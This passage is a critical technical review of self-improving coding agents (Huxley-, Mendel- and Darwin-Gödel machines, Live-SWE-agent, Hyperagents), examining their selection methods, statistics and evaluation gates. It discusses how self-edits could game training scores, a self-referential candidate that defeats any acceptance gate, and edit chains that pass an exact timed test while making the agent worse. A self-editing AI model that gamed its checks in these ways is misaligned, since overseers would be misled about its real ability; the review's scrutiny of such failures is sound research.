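Counting only the new tasks removes the remaining four points, but only if the researchers retest a single version. If they retest five equal finalists and pick the best again, the winner will score about 45% on average. Testing all 40 versions on the extra tasks would reduce the problem throughout the search, but it would cost about $33,000 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of $350 for 60 tasks.

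### Judging a version by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "clade" for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues, a group that includes Schmidhuber, define a version's "clade-metaproductivity" roughly as follows:

```
CMP(a) = expected true score of the best version among a and its descendants
         when the search ends
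```

This depends on edits that nobody has made yet, so the program has to estimate it from the descendants that already exist:

```
estimate(a) = tasks solved by a and its descendants
              / tasks attempted by a and its descendants
```

Suppose version A solved 6 of 10 tasks, and its two children solved 2 of 10 and 3 of 10. Version B solved 4 of 10, and its children solved 6 of 10 and 15 of 20. A has the higher score of its own, 60% to 40%. But the estimate pools each version's results with its children's, which puts B ahead by 25/40 ≈ 63% to 11/30 ≈ 37%.

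The program then chooses a parent by Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing between uncertain options. It draws a random success rate for each version from the range that fits that version's results so far, and the version with the highest draw makes the next edit. A version with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes wins. If only A and B were available, A would win 1% to 2% of the draws early in the search. The ranges narrow as the budget runs down, so the program explores less.

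Children that crash now count against their parents. If a parent solves 24 of 60 tasks and then produces five children that crash and fail four tasks each, the parent's estimate falls from 40% to 24/80 = 30%. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, those children would not have changed the parent's chance of selection.

The target is the best descendant's score, but the estimate averages the descendants' scores, so a line with one excellent version and many poor ones can look mediocre. Wang and colleagues reduce this gap by running more tests on versions that do well, which gives good descendants more weight in the average.

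The paper also proves that a program with access to the exact CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. At each step, a Gödel machine chooses between keeping the parent and switching to the child, and the exact CMP is the value of each option. The proof assumes that only the final version's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that searching for proofs uses none of the budget and that each edit uses one unit of it. The proof does not cover the estimate of CMP that the real system uses.

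### Fifty-five versions from 800 tests

At each step, the Huxley-Gödel Machine either creates a new version or tests an existing one on one more task, rather than testing each new version on a batch of tasks straight away. It creates a version whenever the number of versions is no greater than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. With 800 tests, it can therefore create about 55 versions and test each an average of 15 times. At 60 tests per version, 800 tests would cover only 13 versions.

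Pooling the results of a whole family reduces the noise that comes from running so few tests per version, but it doesn't remove every bias. The system runs many tests in parallel and acts on results as they arrive. Easy tasks tend to finish first, so early results can make a version look better than it is. Wang and colleagues saw many versions succeed on their first ten tasks, after which their success rates dropped quickly. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests, but most versions in an 800-test run never get that many.

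To make the final choice, the program ranks each version by a percentile of the range of success rates consistent with its results. With a low percentile, a version that solved 32 of 40 tasks ranks above one that solved 5 of 5.

### Does a good score predict good descendants?

After each run, Wang and colleagues checked how well different measures would have predicted the highest score among each version's descendants. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. Versions whose predictions are based on more tests get more weight.

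| Predictor | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, in SICA's run | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Descendants' record, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine's run | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The last row excludes the version's own results and the whole branch that contained its best descendant, because the predictor would otherwise have included part of the outcome being predicted. Without the weighting, the figures in that row are 0.51 and 0.87.

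A version's own score was a weak predictor of its best descendant's score in all four runs. Noise explains some of this, and so does the measure itself. A version's descendants include all the descendants of its children, so its best descendant can never score lower than theirs. In a line of versions that score 40%, 47% and 53%, the first two have the same best descendant, although the first scores lower than the second. Early versions therefore have low scores and excellent descendants even if better coders always make better edits.

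The comparison also used different versions for each predictor, because each row comes from a separate run. A fairer test would apply both to the same versions and then give each version an equal budget for making children. The mismatch between score and potential is probably real, but these correlations may exaggerate it.

### Scores and costs

Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent and a budget of 800 task attempts. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 made the edits and the cheaper GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, a large Qwen3-Coder model made the edits and a small one solved the tasks; both are open-weight. The experiments cost about $5,000, compared with $22,000 for one run of the original Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench.

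| | Start | SICA | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 40.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Processor hours | | did not finish | 1,231 | 517 |
| Polyglot | 20.3% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Processor hours | | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine on each benchmark (34 against 32 of 60, and apparently 18 against 16 of 59). The standard error of the SWE-bench difference is about 9 points, so a rerun could easily reverse the order. The time saving is much clearer, but the hours include idle processor time set aside for the run, so a system that keeps every processor busy uses fewer hours whichever versions it chooses to edit. Much of the saving may come from running edits and tests in parallel.

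SICA's run on SWE-bench failed after 360 attempts because its requests had become too long for the model to accept. This may have happened because SICA lets its editor read the whole history of earlier versions. If so, SICA lost its ability to edit because its records grew, not because of a bad edit, much as Gödel Agent's history exhausted the memory of smaller computers.

In a larger experiment, the Huxley-Gödel Machine made 8,000 attempts across all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and its score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. To check for overfitting, Wang and colleagues tested the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks, 93 of them also in Verified. On the other 207 tasks it scored 40.1%, up from 34.8% for the starting agent. The gain was 11 tasks, a little over one standard error.

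The claim of "human-level" agent design rests on a comparison with SWE-agent, a leading human-built agent. When both used GPT-5 mini on the same 207 tasks, the evolved agent solved one more than SWE-agent. It also solved one more with GPT-5 than SWE-agent did with Claude 4 Sonnet, though that comparison involved different models. The two agents are about equal, which is still notable because the evolved agent started with only a shell tool.

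Wang and colleagues do not report how many children crashed, lost the ability to edit code or scored below their parents. The published algorithm adds every child to the archive without separately checking that it can still edit code, so a broken child fails tasks until the program stops choosing it.

The paper describes some unusual child agents. One rewrote its editing routine so that a single request set off several rounds of self-editing, which violates the proof's assumption that every edit uses the same amount of resources. The paper calls this agent "self-motivated", but a loop in the code is enough to explain its behavior. Many versions also saved their changes as a patch file in their own repository, so later patches contained patches to earlier patches.

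### Giving the editor more than one failure

In the Darwin and Huxley systems, each edit starts from one failed task, which may have failed for a reason that will never recur. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of choosing a parent and used three kinds of edit:

- "Clonal mutation" is the existing method. The model reads the log of one failed task and proposes a general improvement.
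- "Reaction-norm mutation" uses the same version's logs from two tasks, at least one of them a failure. The model looks for a weakness that shows up in both.
- "Cross-lineage hybridization" uses logs from two versions in different branches that attempted the same task, where at least one failed. If only one failed, that version is the one to edit. If both did, the program edits the one from the better-scoring line.

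In hybridization, the model reads what the other version did and tries to build the same behaviour into its own scaffold, without copying code between versions. When all three kinds of edit are possible, the program picks the single-failure edit 10% of the time and each of the others 45%. The extra evidence comes from existing logs, so it needs no new tests.

In one example, version 3 could not solve a JavaScript exercise called "queen-attack". Version 8, in another branch, solved it, having inherited an instruction to read a project's tests as an exact specification of names, values and error messages. An edit based on a comparison of the two branches produced version 15, a descendant of version 3 that also solved the exercise.

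The system also keeps a list of tasks that any version has failed. The list is meant to make the system choose these tasks more often, so that different branches have failures in common to compare. But all the experiments gave listed tasks a weight of 1.0, the same as every other task, so the list had no effect on which tasks were chosen.

### The proof and the simulation

Liu and colleagues support the method with a simplified model in which an agent has 100 features, each either right or wrong, and a task needs five particular features to be right. Every corrected feature brings the agent one step closer to the ideal, and features never interfere with each other.

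In this model, one failed task leaves five suspects. If only one of them is wrong, an edit aimed at random finds it one time in five. If two failed tasks share the same faulty feature, it must be among the features that both tasks need. The average number of those is

```
1 + (5 − 1)² / (100 − 1)  ≈  1.16
```

so the edit finds the fault about 86% of the time. Comparing a failure with another version's success can also rule out suspects. The proof concludes that both new kinds of edit are more likely to fix a fault than the single-failure edit.

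The conclusion follows largely from assuming that the two failures have a common cause. In this model, two randomly drawn tasks need a common feature only 23% of the time, and comparing two unrelated failures could lead to an edit of something that already works. Liu and colleagues state this assumption, and also assume that faults are few, that the other version's log is informative and that the language model can use the comparison.

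Their simulation also assumes the advantage. A single-failure edit has a 25% chance of fixing a fault, and the new edits have 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2 times that chance. The Mendel system did better than the Huxley system whenever the multiplier was above 1 and about as well when it was 1. This shows that a search can turn better edits into faster progress, but only experiments with a language model can show whether two logs lead to better edits than one. Every simulated edit also has a 5% chance of breaking a feature, a rate chosen for the model rather than measured on real agents, and no edit can crash the agent.

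### Results on real agents

For the main experiments, Liu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, both to edit the agents' code and to solve tasks. Each system had 200 task attempts and 24 edits. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the starting agent solved 41, the Huxley system's best version solved 44, and the Mendel system's best version solved 47. The three-task difference between the two systems is small enough to be due to chance.

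The gap on the Polyglot subset was much larger. The starting agent scored 50.8%. The table also includes two reduced versions of the Mendel system, each without one of the new kinds of edit, and the chosen version's score during the search.

| System | Chosen version's record in the search | Score on the Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 10 of 14 | 77.9% |
| Mendel, without two-task edits | 42 of 50 | 79.7% |
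| Mendel, without cross-lineage edits | 14 of 16 | 74.6% |
| Mendel, all three kinds of edit | 32 of 35 | 93.2% |

The full system beat the Huxley system by nine tasks, about 2.4 standard errors. Its best version then solved 210 of the 225 tasks in the full Polyglot set (93.3%), so the high score wasn't due to the smaller test set.

The proof predicts that each new kind of edit should help by itself, but neither of the reduced versions, which had one kind each, did clearly better than the Huxley system, which had none. The two kinds may help only in combination, or one run in four may have done unusually well. Liu and colleagues say the cost of the experiments limited the number of separate runs.

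The records in the middle column also show that a short test can mislead. The version that solved 14 of 16 tasks looked better than the one that solved 10 of 14, but it did worse on the full subset. In every run, some version had a perfect record on just 2 to 15 tests, and the program rightly selected versions with more evidence.

The best Polyglot agent was three edits away from the start. One told it to read the existing code and tests first, and another made it write down the required names and error messages before coding. The last edit added a loop that runs the tests and asks the model for repairs, up to five times. The printed code for that loop appears to have a flaw, shown here in simplified form:

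```python
exit_code = 0                                   # 0 means the tests passed
found = re.search(r"exit code (\d+)", output)
if found: exit_code = int(found.group(1))
```

Ordinary test reports rarely contain the words "exit code". Unless the shell tool adds them, the agent treats failed tests as passed and leaves the loop after one run. Liu and colleagues say the loop lets the agent recover from failures, but the other two edits, or luck, may explain more of the score than the loop does.

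The Mendel system's improvements carried over to other tests, but the Huxley system's large gain on Polyglot did not. Liu and colleagues ran the agents that had evolved on Polyglot on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The starting agent solved 10, the Huxley system's agent 8 and the Mendel system's agent 16. On 60 tasks from a multilingual version of SWE-bench, they solved 25, 26 and 33 respectively. The Huxley agent's drop from 10 to 8 is too small to count as a clear regression.

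In another experiment, they used Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model that specialises in coding but is weaker at general reasoning. The Mendel system raised its SWE-bench score from 33.3% to 41.7%. They conclude that self-improvement depends on diagnosing failures as well as on writing code. That is plausible, but the larger model gained five tasks, almost as many as the six the smaller model gained, and its final score was lower mainly because it started lower.

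The paper also doesn't report how many children failed or performed worse than their parents. The algorithm discards invalid children, and both systems finished with 24 versions after 24 edits, so either no child was invalid or the 24 edits exclude failed ones. Some versions had taken only two tests, so a count of worse children would mean little.

### What no automatic test can guarantee

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no test can make the right decision about every edit to unrestricted programs. They consider a gate, a program that always stops and either accepts or rejects an edit. The gate is reliable if it accepts only improvements, and it never blocks progress if it accepts every improvement.

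The proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite. Suppose the only task is to return 1, and the parent returns 0:

```python
def candidate():
    if gate(parent, candidate) == "accept":
        return 0            # no better than the parent
    return 1                # better than the parent
```

The candidate is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it, so the gate either accepts it and is unreliable, or rejects it and blocks progress. A standard theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own complete code, as this candidate does.

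It doesn't help to relax the requirement so that the gate only has to find one improvement whenever a source of proposals contains one, instead of judging every edit. Moser and colleagues show that the source can include a candidate that responds to the gate's choice in the same way. Letting the gate decide randomly with a limited error rate doesn't help either. Keeping the gate secret makes the bad candidate harder to construct but doesn't remove it.

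Either guarantee is easy to achieve alone, because a gate can reject every change to be reliable or accept every change to avoid blocking progress. The Gödel machine's gate, which requires proof, is reliable and more useful than one that rejects everything, but Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements.

Both guarantees hold again if there are finitely many candidates and each has a time limit. The gate can then run each candidate up to the limit and compare the results. The contrary candidate no longer works because it would have to run the whole gate, which takes longer than the candidate's time limit.

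The Huxley-Gödel Machine allows an hour per attempt and has a fixed budget, so it belongs in this bounded setting, as do the other systems here with time limits and a fixed number of tests. None of their published edits contains anything like the contrary candidate, so the impossibility result doesn't limit them. But the recovered guarantees assume that the gate can compute the score exactly, and these systems estimate it from a few tasks, using a model whose replies vary. Telling a 45% version from a 40% version would take about 1,200 independent tasks for each, allowing 5% wrong acceptances and 20% missed improvements, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine's whole budget is 800 attempts for about 55 versions.

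*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the Darwin Gödel Machine's frozen models as a fixed resource. With that resource, one unchanging program could simulate the entire archive and all its edits, so self-editing can't let the system solve problems that no program with the same resources could. This limit has little practical effect, because the benefit of a better editing tool is that it helps an agent finish within an hour.

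The result from Moser and colleagues that bears most directly on these systems concerns repeated edits. Even an exact test with a time limit can accept a series of changes that each make the agent worse. Suppose there are six tasks, and an answer that arrives after the limit counts as a failure:

| Version | Correct in time | Correct but too late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
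| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each edit makes one answer faster but breaks another that the test doesn't cover. Every edit therefore looks like an improvement, although the agent ends up solving half as many tasks. This can happen without the agent trying to game the score.

SICA's five-minute limit could have had this effect, though nobody has checked. Wang and colleagues raised their limit from one hour to five hours in their larger experiment to reduce the risk of eliminating stronger but slower agents. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally retesting with a larger budget, which would reveal answers lost because they were slow.

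## Late 2025 to 2026: changing tools mid-task and rewriting the improvement procedure

In the Darwin, Huxley and Mendel systems, an agent changes its code only between tasks, and people wrote the procedure that turns a failed task into an edit. Two projects each removed one of these limits. In Live-SWE-agent (November 2025), the model writes new tools while it is solving a task and does not keep them for the next task. In Hyperagents (2026), the agent can rewrite the part of itself that makes the edits.

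### Tools that last for one task

In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from mini-SWE-agent, a human-written scaffold of about 100 lines whose only tool runs shell commands. They left its control loop unchanged but added instructions to the opening prompt for writing tools as Python scripts, including a request for at least a simple editing tool. They also added a short message after every command, prompting the model to consider whether another tool would help.

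This needs no new mechanism, because the model can create a script with one shell command and run it with the next. In the ten-line sketch at the start, the `TOOLS` line would never change.

One of the tasks came from Open Library, an online book catalogue whose code reads library records in a binary format called MARC. The paper shows part of the tool that the model wrote for this task. Together with the prompts, it suggests a session roughly like this:

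1. The scaffold sends the model the issue and the location of the code. The model replies with one shell command, perhaps to list the files.
2. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, a code for success or failure, and the reminder about tools.
3. The model tries to look at a test record, but ordinary commands print a binary file as gibberish.
4. The model writes `marc_analyzer.py` in a temporary folder, outside the project.
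5. The script prints the record's language fields. The model compares them with the issue, finds the faulty function and changes it with an editing tool it has also written.
6. The model runs the script again, tries some unusual cases and submits the patch. The next task starts with only the shell.

In simplified form, the script looks like this:

```python
from openlibrary.catalog.marc import MarcBinary, read_edition   # the project's own code
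record = MarcBinary(open(sys.argv[1], "rb").read())
edition = read_edition(record)
print("Languages:", edition.get("languages", "NOT FOUND"))
```

The script calls the code that the model is trying to repair, so running it is a quick way to see whether a fix changed anything. Any field the project misreads will also be wrong in the script's output, so the script is not an independent check.

A custom editing tool can also prevent a common mistake, in which a model treats a failed edit as a successful one. The standard command `sed` reports success even when it finds nothing to replace, but the tool in the paper prints a warning when the old text is missing.

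### Small gains and one large loss

Xia and colleagues tested four models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and used a random 50 of them for further comparisons. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with the unmodified scaffold ("before") and with the two additions ("after").

| Model | Before, 500 tasks | After, 500 tasks | Before, 50 tasks | After, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
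| GPT-5 nano | | | 44 | 14 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8 | 63.0 | 60 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 68.4 | 60 | 68 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6 | 75.4 | 62 | 76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 77.4 | | |

On the full benchmark, each of the four models gained between 3 and 5 points. Any one of these gains could be luck, since two identical runs typically differ by about 2 points, according to figures from Bjarnason and colleagues. But all four models improved, and their average gain of 3.7 points is more than three times its likely error. Part of the gain may come from differences in setup, because the "before" scores are from earlier published runs. The average cost per task changed little, except for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, where it rose from $0.56 to $0.68.

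GPT-5 nano, the smallest model, fell from 22 solved tasks to 7, too large a drop to be noise. Xia and colleagues read its logs and found that it did not understand the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop. GPT-5 mini lost one task on the small test but gained 16 on the large one, so almost all the evidence that weaker models do worse comes from nano. Of two other Claude models, one gained two tasks out of 50 and the other gained three.

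The small test probably exaggerates the benefit for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It gained seven tasks out of 50, but would have gained two or three if it had solved the same share of tasks as on the whole benchmark. This also affects the test of the reminder message. The agent solved 76% of the 50 tasks with the reminder and 64% without it, although it wrote almost as many tools without it (2.9 per task instead of 3.3). The reminder may well help, but probably by less than 12 percentage points.

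On 60 tasks, Live-SWE-agent solved 39 and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34. The starting scaffold matters a great deal in this comparison. With GPT-5 mini on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent scored 61.4% after 8,000 test attempts, while mini-SWE-agent, a 100-line program written by people, scored 59.8% without any self-editing.

Live-SWE-agent scored 45.8% on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. SWE-agent, a scaffold of nearly 7,000 lines, scored 43.6% with the same model. The difference is about 16 tasks and could be chance, but Live-SWE-agent did at least as well with a simpler scaffold.

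### How far a bad edit reaches

In Live-SWE-agent, a faulty tool can spoil only the task it was written for. Tools cannot change the control loop or the shell, so a script that crashes returns an error message, and the model can repair the script or ignore it. If the model keeps repeating itself, the scaffold stops it after 250 steps or $3 in spending.

An edit that a system keeps can do damage for much longer than a tool it discards after one task. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent had a tool that inserted text one line too low, and any descendant would have inherited it. If one edit in 50 introduces a serious fault that tests miss, a line of versions has a 26% chance of carrying at least one such fault after 15 edits, and the chance grows with each further edit. At the same rate, an agent that writes three or four tools per task and discards them would meet a fault in about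 6% of tasks, however many tasks it does.

Discarding tools after each task also loses the useful ones. At 3.3 tools per task, the agent would write about 1,600 scripts to complete SWE-bench Verified, many of them for the same jobs of editing, viewing or searching files. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools for later tasks, which would reduce this repetition but also allow faults to spread between tasks again.

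Starting each task with a clean scaffold doesn't help when the cause of the damage lies outside the tools. GPT-5 nano did this and still lost two thirds of its score, because the same model and prompt caused the same problems each time.

### An editor that can rewrite itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent could get better at carrying out o1's requests for changes but could not alter how o1 came up with them. *Hyperagents*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, puts both jobs into one editable program:

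```python
def solve(task): ...                    # the task agent
def modify(archive, rounds_left): ...   # the meta agent: edits solve, modify or both
```

The first `modify` has a shell, a file editor and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It also has access to earlier versions, their scores and the number of rounds remaining.

The researchers wanted a system that could improve at tasks unrelated to programming, where a higher score does not necessarily mean the agent is better at editing its own code, so they ran the system on two new tasks at once. In one, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot while the robot learns to move.

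The agent could not change the scoring program, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. The researchers fixed these to prevent the agent from gaming the evaluation and to keep runs comparable. An appendix reports early experiments in which the agent could edit the selection rule. The agent never saw the final test tasks, though the paper acknowledges that the agent could still game the training scores.

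The rule for choosing parents is close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but the S-shaped curve is now centred on the average of the three best scores instead of a fixed 50%. The standard for a good parent therefore rises as the archive improves.

### Which broken versions get through

A child joins the archive only if it is valid, which the published algorithm describes as having compiled. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a crash therefore wastes only one round, whereas Gödel Agent's edits to its own improvement module could end the run.

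A second filter saves money by testing each child on a few tasks first. If the child fails on either kind of task, it gets zero for the remaining tasks of both kinds. For paper review, it must make at least one correct prediction out of ten. Coin flips would pass 99.9% of the time, so this test catches agents that produce no usable answer but not agents with poor judgement.

The filter for Polyglot, which the researchers used in a separate experiment, is much stricter. A child must solve at least five of the first ten tasks. The system's median result after 80 rounds was 34% of tasks solved. If the first ten tasks were typical, a version at that level would pass less than a quarter of the time. Either those ten tasks are easier than average or the filter rejects many working versions along with the broken ones.

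Neither filter, as described, tests whether `modify` still works, and an agent can score well on paper review after losing the ability to edit. Such an agent would stay in the archive and be more likely to be chosen as a parent, because the selection rule favours versions with few working children. A version with a broken `modify` and no working children is four times as likely to be chosen as one with the same score and three working children. The system can still choose other parents, so one such version would slow the run but not end it.

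The main results don't include a count of failed versions. The researchers have released their logs, including the failures, so others could produce one.

### Removing one part at a time

Each method had five runs of 100 rounds. The table shows the median score of the best agent on tasks it had not seen. The maximum score for paper review is 1.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
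| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Starting meta agent makes every edit | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| No archive, latest version edits | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, prompt rewritten by people | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.63 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format. Guessing at random in the right format would score about 0.5, so fixing the format accounted for much of the rise to 0.71. The best agent still scored higher than the human-made reviewer, which scored 0.63.

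A median of zero means that at least three of the five runs ended with an agent that scored zero. Without the archive, though, at least one run reached 0.56 or more on paper review. The gap between the full and reduced systems is therefore partly due to how reliably each produced an agent that scored above zero.

The full system was significantly better than both reduced versions (p < 0.05), but there were only five runs. If the signed-rank test, which compares pairs of results, was applied to whole runs, it could hardly reach that threshold unless the full system won all five pairs. Even then, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so the test must have been one-sided or approximate. The evidence is good but weaker than the table suggests.

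The hyperagents did roughly as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine after people rewrote its prompt for the new tasks, but not significantly better. This is a more modest result than beating the unadapted version. On Polyglot, where the Darwin Gödel Machine's prompt already suited the task, the hyperagents rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 search tasks, compared with 38.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

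On the robot task, the agents had trained on walking forward and had to write a new reward for raising the body as high as possible. The hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often wrote ones that only made it stand tall.

The researchers tested the new `modify` most directly on a third task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze the meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to improve a grader. They also transferred each half of the agent separately.

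| Transferred to the new task | Median gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither half | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both halves | 0.63 |

So the improvement procedure itself had become better, even on a new task. Chen and colleagues found that most studies lacked this swap test. The starting grader again scored zero because of its output format, so part of the 0.62 comes from fixing that format, which the evolved meta agent had probably learned to do.

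The advantage also shrank over time. When the researchers let the whole system keep editing itself for 200 rounds, it scored 0.61 starting from the original agent and 0.64 starting from the transferred ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier experience helped the system reach a good grader sooner, but didn't clearly lead to a better one. The researchers do not claim self-accelerating improvement.

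### A regression in the agent's own notes

The hyperagents' changes to themselves included a memory of past versions. According to the notes from one run, version 64 predicted paper decisions with 61% accuracy and accepted 53% of papers. The hyperagents then tried to combine version 64's balance with the sharper criticism of version 55, which had been too harsh. Version 66 accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%.

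If each version had been tested on 100 papers, a nine-point fall in accuracy would be only about 1.3 standard errors, but the jump in the acceptance rate is unmistakable. Version 66 accepted almost every paper, and because about half the papers in the sample had actually been accepted, it still got about half of them right. Judged by accuracy alone, this serious fault would have looked like ordinary fluctuation.

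In its notes, the agent blamed an over-correction in version 65, and in its next edit it added explicit criteria for rejection. The agent also wrote a tracker that subtracts the average score of the previous five versions from that of the latest five. This difference can mislead because consecutive versions may have different parents, as in SICA's table.

### Keeping a bad editor

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a "task agent" edits programs that learn to solve optimisation problems, while a "hyper agent" edits the task agent's instructions and its own. Both agents use the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If an edited program stops with a syntax or runtime error, it gets no score and the system never selects it as a parent.

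This protects the project but not necessarily the agents that edit it. In the published algorithm, the archive stores projects, while one pair of agents carries over from each round to the next. Suppose round 30 produces a broken project and a worse hyper agent. Round 31 can return to an earlier project, but unless the software also restores the old agents, the worse hyper agent would edit it, and the bad self-edit would affect every later round, as in Gödel Agent. The Hyperagents system avoids this by storing `solve` and `modify` together as one version.

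### Bold and cautious instructions

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with Claude Opus 5. The agent edits a solver, a separate program that plays a game or packs circles into a square, so most of the experiment does not involve self-edits in the sense used here. The agent's instructions stay fixed, as does Claude Code, the program around the model. The agent can write tools and notes for later sessions, and so builds up part of its own working environment, but the score measures the solver's performance.

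Each run has 15 sessions of up to half an hour. A session starts with only the files that the previous session saved with the version-control program Git, and the agent has no memory of earlier conversations. The agent reads its log, makes one change, tests it, writes down the result and saves. At the end of the run, a separate program scores every saved solver on data the agent never saw.

Liang and colleagues varied a statement of about 130 words on how to choose the next change. The "openness" statement favoured bold rewrites over small adjustments, and the "conservation" statement favoured the smallest well-tested step. Two others stressed achievement and the good of others. The two controls were irrelevant text of similar length and a sentence stating that the agent has no values. Each of the six conditions was run ten times on each of six tasks, for a total of 360 runs and 5,400 sessions.

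Across the tasks, openness did better than the no-values control and conservation did worse. The contrast was clearest on a programming-contest problem about drawing a shape around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. The average scores were 571,927 for openness, 550,220 for no values and 511,544 for conservation, and every openness run beat every conservation run. The conservation solvers all kept the same basic search method, while the openness solvers all replaced it.

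This is some evidence that an agent that makes only small, safe edits may avoid regressions but stay with a method that can't improve much further. Bold changes are less risky here than in Gödel Agent, because a bad solver cannot damage the program that runs the next session. Not every difference in the study is reliable. With 30 comparisons against the no-values control, one or two would pass the 5% threshold by chance, and on the game 2048 even the irrelevant-text condition scored significantly below the control.

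Neither the final scores nor the averaged curves show how often an edit made a solver worse. Averaging can hide one run's fall. If nine runs gain three points in a session and the tenth loses ten, the average still rises by 1.7. The paper's other main measure, the area under each curve, doesn't count falls either. Since the scoring program produces a result for every session, the researchers could count the falls without running the agents again.

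In a follow-up on the contest problem, the agent could rewrite its values statement in every session. Hyperagents allows something close to this, since the statement guides the choice of edits. The gap between the best and worst conditions shrank about threefold. The conservation condition improved, but the openness condition got significantly worse, so an agent with a good procedure lost some of its advantage by editing it. Most of the statements became specific to the task and grew to several times their original length.

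The same study tested two cheaper Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku, and both scored lower. Haiku made little progress over the 15 sessions, whether it was told to be bold or cautious. Unlike GPT-5 nano, though, it did not clearly lose ability by trying to improve.

### Breakage rates with newer models

The clearest counts of breakage come from experiments with older models, GPT-4o in Gödel Agent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Neither Hyperagents nor the study by Liang and colleagues gives a comparable figure in its main results. Newer models write better code, so agents built on them probably crash less often when they edit themselves, but these experiments don't show how much less.

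If an agent makes 15 edits and none breaks it, as seems to have happened with SICA, the true breakage rate could still be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level. Eighty edits without a failure would lower that limit to about 4%.

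## Whether the agents tracked which code was their own

An agent can edit its own code successfully without knowing that the code is its own, and an agent that does know can still make a coding error such as misspelling a variable. Counts of crashes and lost abilities therefore can't show whether an agent keeps track of which program it is. The prompts and code of the four main systems are better evidence, because they show how much each model had to work out for itself.

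### Four abilities and how to test them

"Knowing that the code is one's own" covers at least four abilities.

- Finding the code that is running. A tester could put two nearly identical copies of an agent in two folders, start one of them and ask it which folder it is running from.
- Predicting how an edit will change one's own later behaviour. Before the new version starts, the tester asks the agent which tools it will have and what it will do first, then compares the answer with what happens.
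- Preserving what the next edit needs. The tester asks for a simplification that makes it tempting to delete the file-editing tool, and counts how often the tool survives.
- Telling the running program from a copy. The agent corrects a faulty tool on disk, and the tester watches whether it tries the correction in a new process or calls the old tool that is still in memory.

These abilities can come apart. An agent may name the right folder and still call the old tool. Even the simplest of the four tests has a trap, which these two lines of Python show:

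```python
import agent
print(agent.__file__)      # the file that this process loaded
```

If an agent prints the path of its `agent` module through its shell, the shell starts a new Python process, which may load `agent` from whichever folder the shell is in. The printed path may therefore differ from the path of the code the agent is running. An agent that can run code inside its own process, as Gödel Agent can, gets the correct path.

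### What each model had to go on

| System | How the model got the code | What the prompt called it | When an edit takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | As text in the prompt | A solution to improve | In the next round |
| Gödel Agent | From the memory of the running process | The model's own class and module | At the next call |
| SICA | From files on disk | A problem to solve, though the overseer's prompt mentions the agent's "own code" | When the new version starts |
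| Darwin Gödel Machine | From a copy of the repository | A software issue about a coding agent | Only in the child |

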